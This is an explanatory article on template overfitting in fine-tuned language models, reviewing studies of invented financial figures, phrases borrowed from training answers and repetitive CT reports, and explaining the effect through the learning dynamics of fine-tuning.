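# Template overfitting in fine-tuned language models

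## What is template overfitting?

Template overfitting occurs when a language model fine-tuned on example answers follows the pattern of those answers on a similar new prompt, even though the new prompt calls for something else. The pattern, or answer template, can be a fixed wording, a typical value or a sequence of solution steps.

Suppose a firm trains a model on 2,000 paragraphs about small companies, each paired with a one-sentence summary. Nearly all the summaries include a revenue figure, and in several dozen of those for food distributors, it is €4.2 million. The firm then gives the model a paragraph about another food distributor, which has opened two depots and hired a finance director. The paragraph contains no revenue figure. The model's summary gives the distributor's revenue as €4.2 million, a figure from the training set, and mentions the two depots.

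### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one: Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which may be a single token or two, "learn" and "-ing". The model writes an answer token by token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

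$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the answer, $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). A pre-trained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, a model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and similar questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on pairs of prompts and desired answers, making those answers more likely.

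From here on, "base model" means the model just before the round of fine-tuning being studied, whether or not it had already learned to follow instructions. The term often refers to the model produced by pre-training alone, but comparing the models before and after a round is more useful for identifying what that round did.

Full-parameter fine-tuning changes all or most of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices. The product of each pair is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a correction built from a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix has only 65,536 trainable numbers. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 this way takes up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a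 third of the GPU memory that full fine-tuning needs.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach similar scores while changing a model in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices that each method produces and found very different structure, so a finding about copying under one method may not hold under the other.

### What fine-tuning rewards

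For one training pair, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning drives down, its loss, is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one it gives 0.1 adds 2.3. Prompt tokens usually add nothing. The RLHF Book explains that developers mask them out so that the model learns to produce answers, not prompts.

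The loss depends only on the probability the model gives each correct token. Suppose a training paragraph does state revenue of €4.2 million. The model can give "4.2" a high probability because the figure is in the paragraph, or because paragraphs about food distributors appeared with that figure earlier in training. If the probability is 0.9, the token adds 0.105 to the loss either way, so the loss doesn't distinguish an answer derived from the input from one recalled because the prompt looks familiar. And if every summary in the training set gives a revenue figure, leaving the figure out never lowers any term in the loss.

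Training puts some indirect pressure on the model to use the input. When similar companies have very different revenues, a recalled figure is usually wrong and incurs a high loss. This pressure weakens when similar examples share their values, or when the model trains on the same pairs often enough to memorize each one.

The loss therefore allows copying but does not require it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that transfer from fine-tuning on worked solutions to other tasks varies with the amount of training, the quality of the data and the capability of the base model. With the same loss, stronger models learned procedures that transferred, while weaker ones imitated the wordiness of the solutions.

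### A working definition

An output is a case of template overfitting when three things hold:

1. The output does not fit the current input, that is, the prompt together with any document in it.
2. The output does fit other items that the model saw in training.
3. The base model does not produce the output from the same input.

The opening case shows why the definition needs all of them. If the paragraph about the distributor had stated revenue of €4.2 million, the summary could match a training summary word for word and still be correct. If the definition required only resemblance to the training set, every answer the model had learned to write well would count as template overfitting.

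If the summary had instead given revenue of €913 million, a figure in none of the 2,000 pairs, it would be just as unfaithful to the paragraph. But the training answers would not explain where the number came from, and removing the examples that contain €4.2 million would not help.

The direct way to check whether a model has memorised a figure is to search the training set, but researchers sometimes rely on weaker evidence. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) studied a real case similar to the invented one and inferred that their models had memorised certain sums of money because the same sums appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. This is good evidence that the input does not determine the sums, but weaker evidence that they were in the training data, since a model might repeatedly generate a number that was not there.

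The output can also match training text that isn't similar to the input. *Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) describes a model that generates commentary on classical verses. An inspection of five outputs for verses outside the training set found long phrases identical to training text, often from entries unrelated to the verse. Four of the five outputs also opened with the same phrase. Five outputs is a very small sample, but long exact matches are unlikely to occur by chance.

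The comparison with the base model tests whether fine-tuning caused the repetition. A model whose pre-training included thousands of company announcements might add a revenue figure to any company summary. If it did so before the firm fine-tuned it, the firm's 2,000 training pairs would not be the cause. Li and Liu made this comparison and found that none of the 14 recurring phrases and values they list appeared in any of the base model's 240 summaries.

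Their base model could already follow instructions, which made comparison easy. A raw pre-trained model may not write a summary at all. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, got round this by giving the base model the prompt plus the fine-tuned model's answer up to a certain token, then checking how highly the base model ranked the next token in that answer. A token outside the base model's top three counts as "shifted", a sign that fine-tuning put it there. In practice, the comparison is often between rates. If the base model includes a stray revenue figure in one of every hundred summaries and the fine-tuned model does so in half of them, fine-tuning is still the likely cause of most of those figures.

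### What the definition leaves out

Much of what fine-tuning teaches is a useful template. Li and Liu scored their model from 1 to 5 on three tasks before and after training it on financial text. Its score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risk factors, largely because it had learned the expected structure. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, mainly because it invented figures. The sizes of these changes are rough, since an automatic scorer graded only ten samples per task. A bullet-point format leaves the content to the source text, but a summary format that customarily includes revenue can lead the model to invent a figure when the source gives none.

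A model may also depend on the form of the prompt, where "template" can mean two things. A chat template is the set of special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A prompt template is a fixed wording of a task, with a slot for each new question. A model can do badly because the markers are missing or the wording is unfamiliar, regardless of what its training answers contained.

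In *ALERT*, an early study of this dependence, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Meta's OPT models (1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters) on ten reasoning datasets, once with bare answers and once with explanations. They tested the models on 20 datasets with five prompt templates. Fine-tuning made the models less robust to changes of template, especially when they were trained on bare answers. Some of the damage was only to the form of the output. The models trained on bare answers scored below the original OPT when answers had to match exactly, but above it when scoring ignored punctuation, articles and extra spaces.

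Yu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models overfit to the prompt template. But their five templates differed in more than phrasing. Four included sample answers with explanations and one did not, so part of the variation may reflect how well models trained without explanations could handle them.

Later models still have the problem. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that larger models and standard instruction tuning raise average scores but leave the sensitivity to phrasing largely intact. In Sadrieh's own tests of four models, the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst throughout. One strange answer may therefore come from an unlucky combination of phrasing and question, so it makes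 sense to rephrase the prompt before blaming the training answers.

In clear-cut cases, opposite tests distinguish template overfitting from dependence on prompt form. A model that depends on prompt form gives a worse answer when a tester rewords the prompt but keeps the task the same. Template overfitting shows up when the tester keeps the wording but changes the facts, and the model's answer doesn't change accordingly.

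In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Every training prompt said that jacks, queens and kings count as 10. When test prompts said that they count as 5, the models tended to keep using 10.

To find out what the models were doing, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the test in which the prompt gave a new rule but the scoring used the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success on this version closely tracked its success on ordinary problems, which means it was solving the training problem even though the prompt set a different one. Early in fine-tuning, the models had mostly followed the new rule. They lost this ability as training continued, although Qwen2.5-7B kept part of it. The wrong answers contradict the prompt, fit the training set and become more common with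 fine-tuning, so they meet the definition of template overfitting even though the experiment was about changed instructions.

Copying from the prompt is different from template overfitting. Users often include sample answers in a prompt to show what they want, and those samples are part of the current input. In the *ALERT* tests, OPT models could follow the form of such samples before any fine-tuning, for instance "the answer is" followed by a reason, and training on answers without reasons weakened that ability. If the firm's prompt had included a sample summary containing €4.2 million, the model could have copied the figure from it. Deleting the sample and rerunning the prompt would be a quick way to check.

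Finally, models fabricate details that have no source in the fine-tuning data. Ghosh and colleagues describe models trained on long, thorough answers. When these models had too little information about a subject, their answers began accurately and then included fabricated details to reach the usual length. Some of these details traced back to the training set, and others appeared to be random. The random ones are hard to classify under any definition, because only the length of the answer is a learned template. Under the three conditions above, they do not count as template overfitting, since no training item contains them.

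### Names for the failure

Researchers have not settled on a name for template overfitting. In *Few-Shot Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Schick and Schütze (2020) called it overfitting when models trained on a handful of examples often reproduced training phrases unrelated to the current input. Ghosh and colleagues use "pattern copying" broadly, for any imitation of the words or style of the training answers, harmless or not. Their narrower finding, that models wrongly borrow tokens from training items about similar concepts, is much closer to template overfitting. So is Li and Liu's "template injection", the insertion of memorised standard values regardless of the input. The RLHF Book informally calls the output of a model that has overfitted in instruction tuning "template-shaped slop".

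The term "template collapse", from *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes a more distantly related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. The model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the input. The symptom is similar to that of template overfitting, but this kind of training provides no example answers from which the model could have learned the reasoning.

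## What have studies of fine-tuned models found?

The most detailed figures come from Li and Liu, who fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had it summarise 240 short passages about companies.

### Invented sums of money

Li and Liu prepared about 1,000 financial writing tasks (summaries, key points and risk factors), 500 questions and answers about accounting, and 2,000 calculations such as ratios and growth rates. They trained a "writing-only" model on the writing tasks and a "mixed" model on all three sets. They trained both with LoRA on a compressed copy of the base model, using one pass through the data.

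The test set consisted of 160 synthetic passages and 80 from the annual reports that US companies file with regulators. Half of each group contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half had none, although some gave percentages. A faithful summary of a passage without absolute amounts would not contain any.

A program searched each summary for sums of money that it could not match to the passage. It flagged 5.4% of the base model's summaries, 82.5% of the writing-only model's and 90.8% of the mixed model's. The number of flagged summaries varied with the type of passage:

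| Passages | Base model | Writing-only model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Annual reports, no amounts (40) | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Annual reports, with amounts (40) | 14 | 36 | 34 |

Almost all the flags on the base model's outputs are false alarms. Li and Liu inspected the 14 from annual reports with amounts and found that the model had copied the figures correctly, but the program flagged them as invented because of their format ("$X million").

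The same fault could in principle inflate the counts for the fine-tuned models. To check the program, two people independently labelled the outputs for 50 of the passages. Among the cases on which they agreed, the program had missed one invented sum and raised seven false alarms, six of them on the base model's summaries. So the true gap between the base model and the others is, if anything, slightly wider than the measured one. Li and Liu also counted amounts written without a currency and vaguer claims, such as stable debt. The program missed nearly half of the cases of these kinds that both people had marked, so the currency counts are more reliable.

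Li and Liu's abstract gives the mixed model's rate as 98%, but the counts in their appendix (218 of 240) give 90.8%. The 98% is probably left over from earlier results from a smaller pool of synthetic passages, which the appendix also mentions. The base model's 5.4% looks like a mistake too, since 15 of 240 is 6.3%.

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations made the problem worse, but their counts only partly support this. The whole increase came from synthetic passages with amounts, where flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76. On annual reports, flagged summaries fell from 72 of 80 to 62.

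### The same figures in unrelated summaries

The fine-tuned models often invented the same sums for different companies, though the sums differed between models. "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% of the mixed model's summaries and none of the writing-only model's, while "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the writing-only model's summaries and only 2% of the mixed model's. Both models also repeated the words "operating cash flow of USD", which appeared in 97% of the writing-only model's summaries and 80% of the mixed model's.

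One passage, from Nvidia's annual report, reported that data centre revenue had grown by 142% but contained no sums of money. The base model's summary kept the 142%. The writing-only model gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, and added that operating income had declined. The mixed model gave the same revenue, growth of 11% and operating cash flow of USD 1011 million. Nvidia's actual revenue that year was about USD 130 billion. The growth rates are the more worrying error, because the models replaced a figure that was in the passage rather than just filling a gap.

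Li and Liu tried to measure how strongly stock phrases are associated with invented sums. The writing-only model produced 236 summaries with a stock phrase, and 84% of them also had an invented sum. None of its summaries without a stock phrase had one, but there were only four of these, too few for a comparison. The mixed model allows a better test because 33 of its summaries had no stock phrase. Sixteen of those still contained an invented sum, compared with 98% of the summaries that had a stock phrase. Some invented sums therefore appeared without a known template.

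All 33 of those summaries were of annual reports, because the mixed model used at least one stock phrase in its summary of every synthetic passage. The synthetic passages resemble the training data more closely than real filings do, so this result is consistent with the model using the template more when the input resembles its training examples.

Li and Liu do not report searching the training data for the repeated figures, and they leave the origin of the templates to future work. The models may not have memorised these figures. Ten of the 14 recurring phrases include a number, such as 3.3 billion, 1033 million or 138 million, and those ten numbers use only the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8. Figures memorised from a varied set of summaries would probably use a wider range of digits.

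Li and Liu had the models choose the most probable token at every step. A model that has learned to put an amount after "operating cash flow of USD" but has no amount to copy might therefore produce the same digits each time, even if no training summary contains that amount. In that case, the template includes the sentence but not the number. Searching the training set for "USD 1011 million" would largely settle whether the number came from a training summary, and Li and Liu have published the scripts that generate their synthetic data.

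### More data or different data

The mixed model trained on 3,500 examples and the writing-only model on 1,000, so quantity could explain the difference between their results. To test this, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 writing tasks. It invented sums in 64.6% of its summaries, a rate 17.9 percentage points lower than the first writing-only model's and 26.2 points lower than the mixed model's. They conclude that the kind of data matters, not the quantity.

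This control is weaker than it looks because, on synthetic passages, the new model tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space. Li and Liu report this repetition in all 27 synthetic samples they cite. The repeated sentences were mostly accurate and left little room for invented sums. Li and Liu accept that this makes the 17.9-point drop unreliable, but say that it does not affect the 26.2-point difference. However, both comparisons use the same 64.6% figure, so if it is too low, the 26.2-point difference is too large.

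The mixed data added both accounting questions and calculations to the writing tasks, and no model in the summarisation test was trained with only one of these additions. The order of training is also unclear, because Li and Liu's main text describes further training of the writing-only model, while their appendix describes a single mixture of all three kinds of data. The experiment therefore cannot establish the claim that calculations caused the damage.

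Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the invented sums. A separate model trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the base model did so on none. Yet the base model left sums out of its summaries when the passage had none.

The main finding holds despite these problems. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never invented a sum, but it did so in most of its summaries after one pass through 1,000 examples, which is only about 63 weight updates at 16 examples per update.

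### Mistakes that match training examples

Ghosh and colleagues started with mistakes in models' answers and looked for them in the training data. They fine-tuned several models, mainly from Meta's Llama 2 family, on general datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 instruction-answer pairs. They used both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning, then tested the models on 800 prompts.

One study classed tokens in fine-tuned models' answers as "shifted" if they were outside the base model's top three choices, and "marginal" if they were its second or third choice. After LoRA fine-tuning, the shifted tokens were mostly sentence openings and style words, such as "However" and "typically". The rest of each answer was close to what the base model would have written. After full-parameter fine-tuning, shifted tokens of every kind appeared throughout the answers.

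Ghosh and colleagues then searched the training set for these tokens. For a Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 AI-written answers, about 81% of the words that began with a shifted token appeared in the training set. That is weak evidence of copying, because most ordinary English words will occur somewhere in 52,000 answers.

Four experts marked the phrases in the models' answers that were false or did not help answer the question. About 72% of these phrases appeared word for word in the training set. About 89% of their tokens were shifted or marginal, which suggests that fine-tuning had at least made the phrases more likely.

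Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often phrases would match by chance, so the 72% has no baseline. They could have estimated one by searching for the correct phrases from the same answers, or by searching for the marked phrases in a collection the model had never seen. A long, odd phrase is unlikely to match by accident, but a short one such as "higher wages" may well appear in a large set of general answers even if the model did not take it from there.

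The experts next read the training examples in which the marked phrases occurred. For models with full-parameter fine-tuning, they linked 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases to the training set, typically to an example about a related concept. For LoRA models, they linked only 13.9% of 500 phrases.

This contrast provides part of the missing comparison. If the experts could find a related example for almost any phrase, they should also have found one for most of the LoRA models' mistakes, so coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the 87%. The argument would be stronger if the experts had not known which kind of model wrote each phrase, but Ghosh and colleagues do not mention hiding this from them.

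Some of the individual links between outputs and training answers are hard to doubt. When one prompt asked whether any type of music would help the user fall asleep, the model didn't recommend any music but gave general sleep advice, including a warning against "benzodiazepenes". A training answer about sleeping better contains the same warning and misspelling. Another prompt asked for a LinkedIn profile template, and the model wrote one for a co-founder of a particular game studio, whose name and history match a training answer about a real developer.

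In another case, the model responded to a question about what causes the northern lights by describing places to see them. It had rephrased a training answer about where to see them. Its statements were true, so checking them would not have revealed that it had answered a different question.

Other links are more speculative. A model gave the smallest dog breed as the "Cheshire Cat", and the experts traced this to a list of famous cartoon cats because both texts were about animals. They also linked an answer about why humans believe in God to a training answer about language as an invention, reasoning that God is the inventor of the universe. Both of those answers contain the strange phrase "long distance trading outputs", so the source is fairly clear, but the reason the model drew on it is not.

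### What "causal" means here

Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal. Their evidence is the experts' judgement and a small test. The experts reworded some prompts to remove the concept shared with the training example. If that concept had triggered the mistake, the model should not make it on the reworded prompt.

Rewording the questions had mixed results. Two rewordings of the dog question still produced the Cheshire Cat. When first asked who created Superman, the model answered Jim Henson, a name from a training example about Sesame Street. When the experts asked who was "credited with the inception" of the character, the model replaced this with Chester Gould. Ghosh and colleagues describe this answer as correct, but Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster created Superman, not Gould, who created Dick Tracy.

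Even a clear success would show only that the answer depends on the wording of the prompt. To show that one training example caused a mistake, a researcher would need to remove the example, retrain the model and see whether the mistake went away, or estimate the effect of doing so. Ghosh and colleagues did neither. They also found it hard to identify the sources of mistakes automatically. On average, a keyword from a mistaken answer had only a 61.6% chance of appearing in the training example that the experts had named as the source of the mistake.

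### LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning

Li and Liu's results count against the idea that LoRA largely prevents template overfitting, which the gap between 87% and 13.9% might suggest. All of their fine-tuned models used LoRA, with matrices of the same rank as in most of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

The two groups trained their models differently. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than full-parameter fine-tuning to learn as much. Li and Liu used a rate four times as high, and their data was far more uniform than a general collection of instructions. Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models may have borrowed little because they learned little beyond the examples' style. The small number of shifted tokens fits this explanation,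 as does the finding that 326 times as much training data barely improved these models' scores.

The full-parameter models may have had the reverse problem. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the factual accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. After training on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 human-written examples, Llama 2 7B scored 3.02 with LoRA and 2.38 with full-parameter fine-tuning. Mistral 7B scored 3.45 and 1.27. A score so close to the minimum suggests that training had damaged the model generally. The 87% figure comes from Llama 2 models, whose accuracy suffered less, but gentler training might have reduced their borrowing too.

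### Shorter training answers

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether shorter training answers would stop models from padding their answers with fabricated details. They had GPT-4 condense LIMA, a collection of 1,000 mostly long, carefully chosen answers. The average training answer fell from 2,504 tokens to 523, and the fine-tuned model's average answer fell from 1,164 tokens to 542.

When asked to explain probability, the model trained on the original answers went on to give a made-up formula for investment returns. The model trained on the condensed answers gave a short, correct definition, but it still lacked some knowledge. When asked for extinct species of bear, it included the polar bear.

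Human experts compared the two models' answers, and Ghosh and colleagues report a significant reduction in hallucinations. Their automatic scores are less direct evidence, because the rise in factual accuracy from 2.94 to 3.16 was between LoRA models, which seldom borrowed from training examples anyway. Neither comparison measured how often the models borrowed phrases, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that long training answers encourage fabrication but does not establish that shorter ones reduce copying.

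Ghosh and colleagues say that similar errors occur in summarisation and coding, but they give few examples. In one, the model summarised a news passage about a slight fall in wage gains, and its bullet points included "Higher wages". The experts traced the phrase to a training answer about the minimum wage. The bullet point contradicts the passage, but the phrase is too common to trace with confidence. They name no training source for the two coding mistakes, which therefore cannot be distinguished from ordinary errors.

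### Outputs that hardly depend on the input

Template overfitting can also produce output that would suit almost any input. An extreme case is the commentary generator in *Vectorizing Classical Tamil*, which reused long training phrases in the five inspected outputs. On 30 unseen verses, its output scored 0.060 for overlap with the real commentary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Commentary picked at random from the same text scored 0.058, so the generated commentary matched the real commentary about as well as commentary on some other verse did. A fixed string of the 25 most frequent words scored higher than both, at 0.108.

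The model also wrote commentary on couplets from a work outside its corpus. The outputs averaged 102 tokens and had a measured overlap of zero with the couplets they were supposed to explain. The scoring method may partly explain this result, because it compared whole words and Tamil builds words by adding endings to stems. If a commentary discussed a word from the verse in another grammatical form, the scoring would not count it as a match.

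The Tamil results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned language models, because the generator was a small network trained from scratch on 1,136 pairs of verses and commentaries. It had little else to draw on, so heavy reuse of the training texts is less surprising than it would be in a large pre-trained model such as Mistral or Llama.

In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) examined four models that write reports from three-dimensional chest CT scans, using a public collection of 25,678 scans with radiologists' reports. They call the failure they found "template collapse". Wang and colleagues gave the same name to a problem in reinforcement learning, but the CT models learned from example reports.

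The models missed most of what the scans showed. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues ranked the possible findings by how common they were, and found that the models reported 19% to 30% of cases for the most common quarter of findings and 0% to 9% for the rarest.

The models' reports were also more repetitive than the radiologists'. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured variety as the number of equally frequent two-word phrases that would be as varied as those in each set of reports. The number was 2,402 for the radiologists and between 271 and 1,393 for the models. Among the models, HULU-Med wrote the most varied reports but still missed most of the findings, so varied wording does not guarantee that a report matches its scan.

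ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with the radiologists' wording, did not reveal the problem. SAMF, the model with the highest ROUGE-L score, reported none of the rarest findings. Most findings are absent from most scans, so a report made of the usual sentences about normal lungs will match much of what a radiologist wrote. For the same reason, a model that learns only the normal report can reach a fairly low training loss.

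The CT models left out abnormalities that were present in the scan, because the usual report has no place for them. In the financial summaries, Li and Liu's models instead added sums that were not in the passage, because their template required them. An omission may be the more dangerous error for a patient, and it is harder to notice in a fluent report.

It is less certain that the cause is the same. A model that cannot recognise a small nodule can do little but write the most probable report, whatever its training answers looked like. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built a system in which a separate classifier checks for 18 findings and passes its results to a language model that had not been fine-tuned. It reported 63% of cases for the rarest quarter of findings, so the scans contain usable information that the other models did not report. But the system also processes the images differently,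 so the comparison cannot separate poor vision from reliance on a template. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also did not compare the four models with their base models or match individual reports to training examples.

### How often it happens

These results cannot be combined into a single rate because the researchers counted different things. Ghosh and colleagues report that 87% of mistaken phrases were borrowed, but not how many answers contained a mistaken phrase. If each faulty answer had one such phrase, 87% would mean about nine answers with borrowed content for a model that gave 10 faulty answers in 100, and about 52 for a model that gave 60.

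Li and Liu's rates are shares of all summaries, which is closer to what a user would want to know, but they count every invented sum, whether or not it recurs. The recurring figures allow a more cautious estimate. "USD 1011 million" alone appeared in half of the mixed model's summaries. The base model, which copied amounts from the passages, never produced it, so the passages very probably did not contain it. At least half of the mixed model's summaries therefore included a stock figure unrelated to the company.

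That rate is high, but the test conditions made the failure more likely. The training set was small and uniform, and half of the test passages lacked the amounts that a financial summary normally includes. Researchers are also more likely to write up a model after noticing that it repeats itself, so an average over published cases would overstate the problem.

Template overfitting can be the usual behaviour in a small model with narrow fine-tuning. In models trained on broad collections of instructions, borrowed phrases can account for most of the mistakes or only a few, depending on the training method and probably on its settings. The models tested by Li and Liu and by Ghosh and colleagues date from 2023, and most had 7 or 13 billion parameters. The rates measured in them may not apply to the much stronger models that developers fine-tune in 2026.

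## How does training on one example change the answer to a similar prompt?

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes its answers to other prompts. If the firm in the opening example trains its model to write "€4.2 million" for one food distributor, the figure also becomes more likely for other food distributors. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the model processes the prompts, which may differ from how similar they look to a reader.

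### From one update to another prompt

At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for what one such step does to the predictions for a different prompt. For an answer of one token, it is

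$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the training prompt, $y_u$ is its answer, $x_o$ is the other prompt and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

- $G$ is the error on the training example, the model's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the model gives "4.2" a probability of 0.3, the entry for "4.2" is −0.7, and the entries for all other tokens add up to 0.7. The minus sign in the formula turns this into a push up for "4.2" and down for the rest. Once the model gives "4.2" a probability of 0.99, the push almost disappears.
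- $K$ is the similarity between the two prompts. It compares how their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, respond to changes in the weights. If the same changes move both sets of logits, $K$ is large. Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, because raising every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities as they were.

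Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of 4s, but also for images of 9s, which look similar. The update hardly changes the predictions for digits that look different. Over many updates, the network comes to confuse 4 with 9 and 5 with 3.

For a longer answer, the formula adds up the effects of all the tokens in the training answer, and the similarity covers both the prompt and the answer so far. A template could therefore reinforce itself as the model writes. A summary may start in a way that fits the company, but once it contains "operating cash flow of USD", the text before the next token closely resembles the text before a figure in the training answers. The usual figure may then be more likely than the similarity between the prompts alone would suggest.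 Li and Liu's models often produced stock phrases and stock figures together, as this explanation would predict, but nobody measured the similarities in those models.

### A worked example

The effect is easy to calculate in a linear softmax model, where each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt. Suppose there are two possible answers, and call a training example with a similar prompt a "neighbour". At the current prompt, the right answer's logit is 1 higher than the logit of the neighbour's answer, so the neighbour's answer has a probability of $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$.

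At the neighbour's own prompt, both answers have a probability of 0.5. One training step with a learning rate of 1 raises the logit of the neighbour's answer there by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. If each prompt's features form a vector of length 1, the logits at the current prompt change by the same amounts multiplied by $s$, the dot product of the two vectors. The right answer's lead falls from 1 to $1-s$, and the probability of the neighbour's answer becomes

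$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1-s}}$$

| Similarity ($s$) | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.475 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The second step has a smaller effect because the neighbour's answer already has a probability of 0.73 at the neighbour's own prompt, so there is less error to correct. With a similarity of 0.9, the step still makes the neighbour's answer the model's first choice at the current prompt.

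In this example, Ren and Sutherland's formula gives an increase in log-probability of $2\eta s(1-q_o)(1-q_u)$, where $q_o$ is the probability of the neighbour's answer at the current prompt before the step, and $q_u$ is its probability at the neighbour's own prompt. When the similarity $s$ is 0.9, the formula predicts a new probability of 0.52, but the actual value is 0.475, because the formula omits terms that matter in such a large step. When $s$ is 0.1, the prediction is almost exact.

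Swapping the two prompts does not change the result. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this for language models in general, again ignoring the smaller terms. Two training examples with conflicting answers therefore lower each other's probability by about the same amount.

The example is much simpler than a real language model, which writes many tokens, each influenced by thousands of training examples. A real model can also copy a figure from the prompt through its attention layers, whereas the example represents all the evidence for the right answer as a fixed lead of 1 logit. The example uses a single number for $K$, which is really a large matrix that can change the direction of a push as well as its strength. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), states that most of its analysis also considers only the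 size of $K$.

The example treats the features as fixed, but fine-tuning can change them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a penalty keeps the weights close to those of the base model, fine-tuning behaves much like learning with fixed similarities. Ren and Sutherland expect similarities to change slowly in ordinary fine-tuning, but caution that treating them as constant may be too strong an assumption. The linear approximation is least reliable when training changes the model a lot, as it may have in some of the full-parameter models Ghosh and colleagues tested.

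### Answers that spread to other questions

Ren and Sutherland tested whether language models behave this way by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public collections of prompts and answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-probability of the correct answer and of several other texts.

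The correct answer became more likely throughout training. Reworded versions of it, which were not in the training set, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Answers to questions from the test set followed the same pattern. Randomly shuffled words became less likely from the start.

This pattern fits the formula. Early in training, the error is large, so training on the correct answer also raises the probability of similar texts. This effect weakens as the error shrinks. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so further increases for the correct answer reduce the total left for the others. Shuffled words are too unlike the correct answer to get the early increase.

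By contrast, when a prompt was paired with the answer to a different training question, that answer kept becoming more likely, but more slowly than the correct one. For example, one prompt asked how to get rid of the smell of cigarettes in a room, and one of the mismatched answers proposed looking at next month's video game releases. No training example combined such a question with such an answer.

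The answers from the test set are a good comparison because they also belonged to other questions. The main difference is that the models had not trained on them. Learning an answer to one question therefore seems to have made that answer more likely for other questions. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how a model ends up using phrases or facts from one answer in another.

However, the experiment paired questions and answers at random, so it is evidence that learned answers spread to other questions, but not that they spread more to similar questions than to others. Ren's thesis argues that they should, and presents this as a hypothesis.

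A higher log-probability for a mismatched answer also doesn't mean that the model will give that answer. In one run, the average log-probability of the correct answers rose from about −130 to −90, which still corresponds to a tiny probability because any particular long text is improbable. A mismatched answer could become a million times more likely and still never appear. The risk is greater for short phrases and numbers, since a small increase in probability can change which token is most likely.

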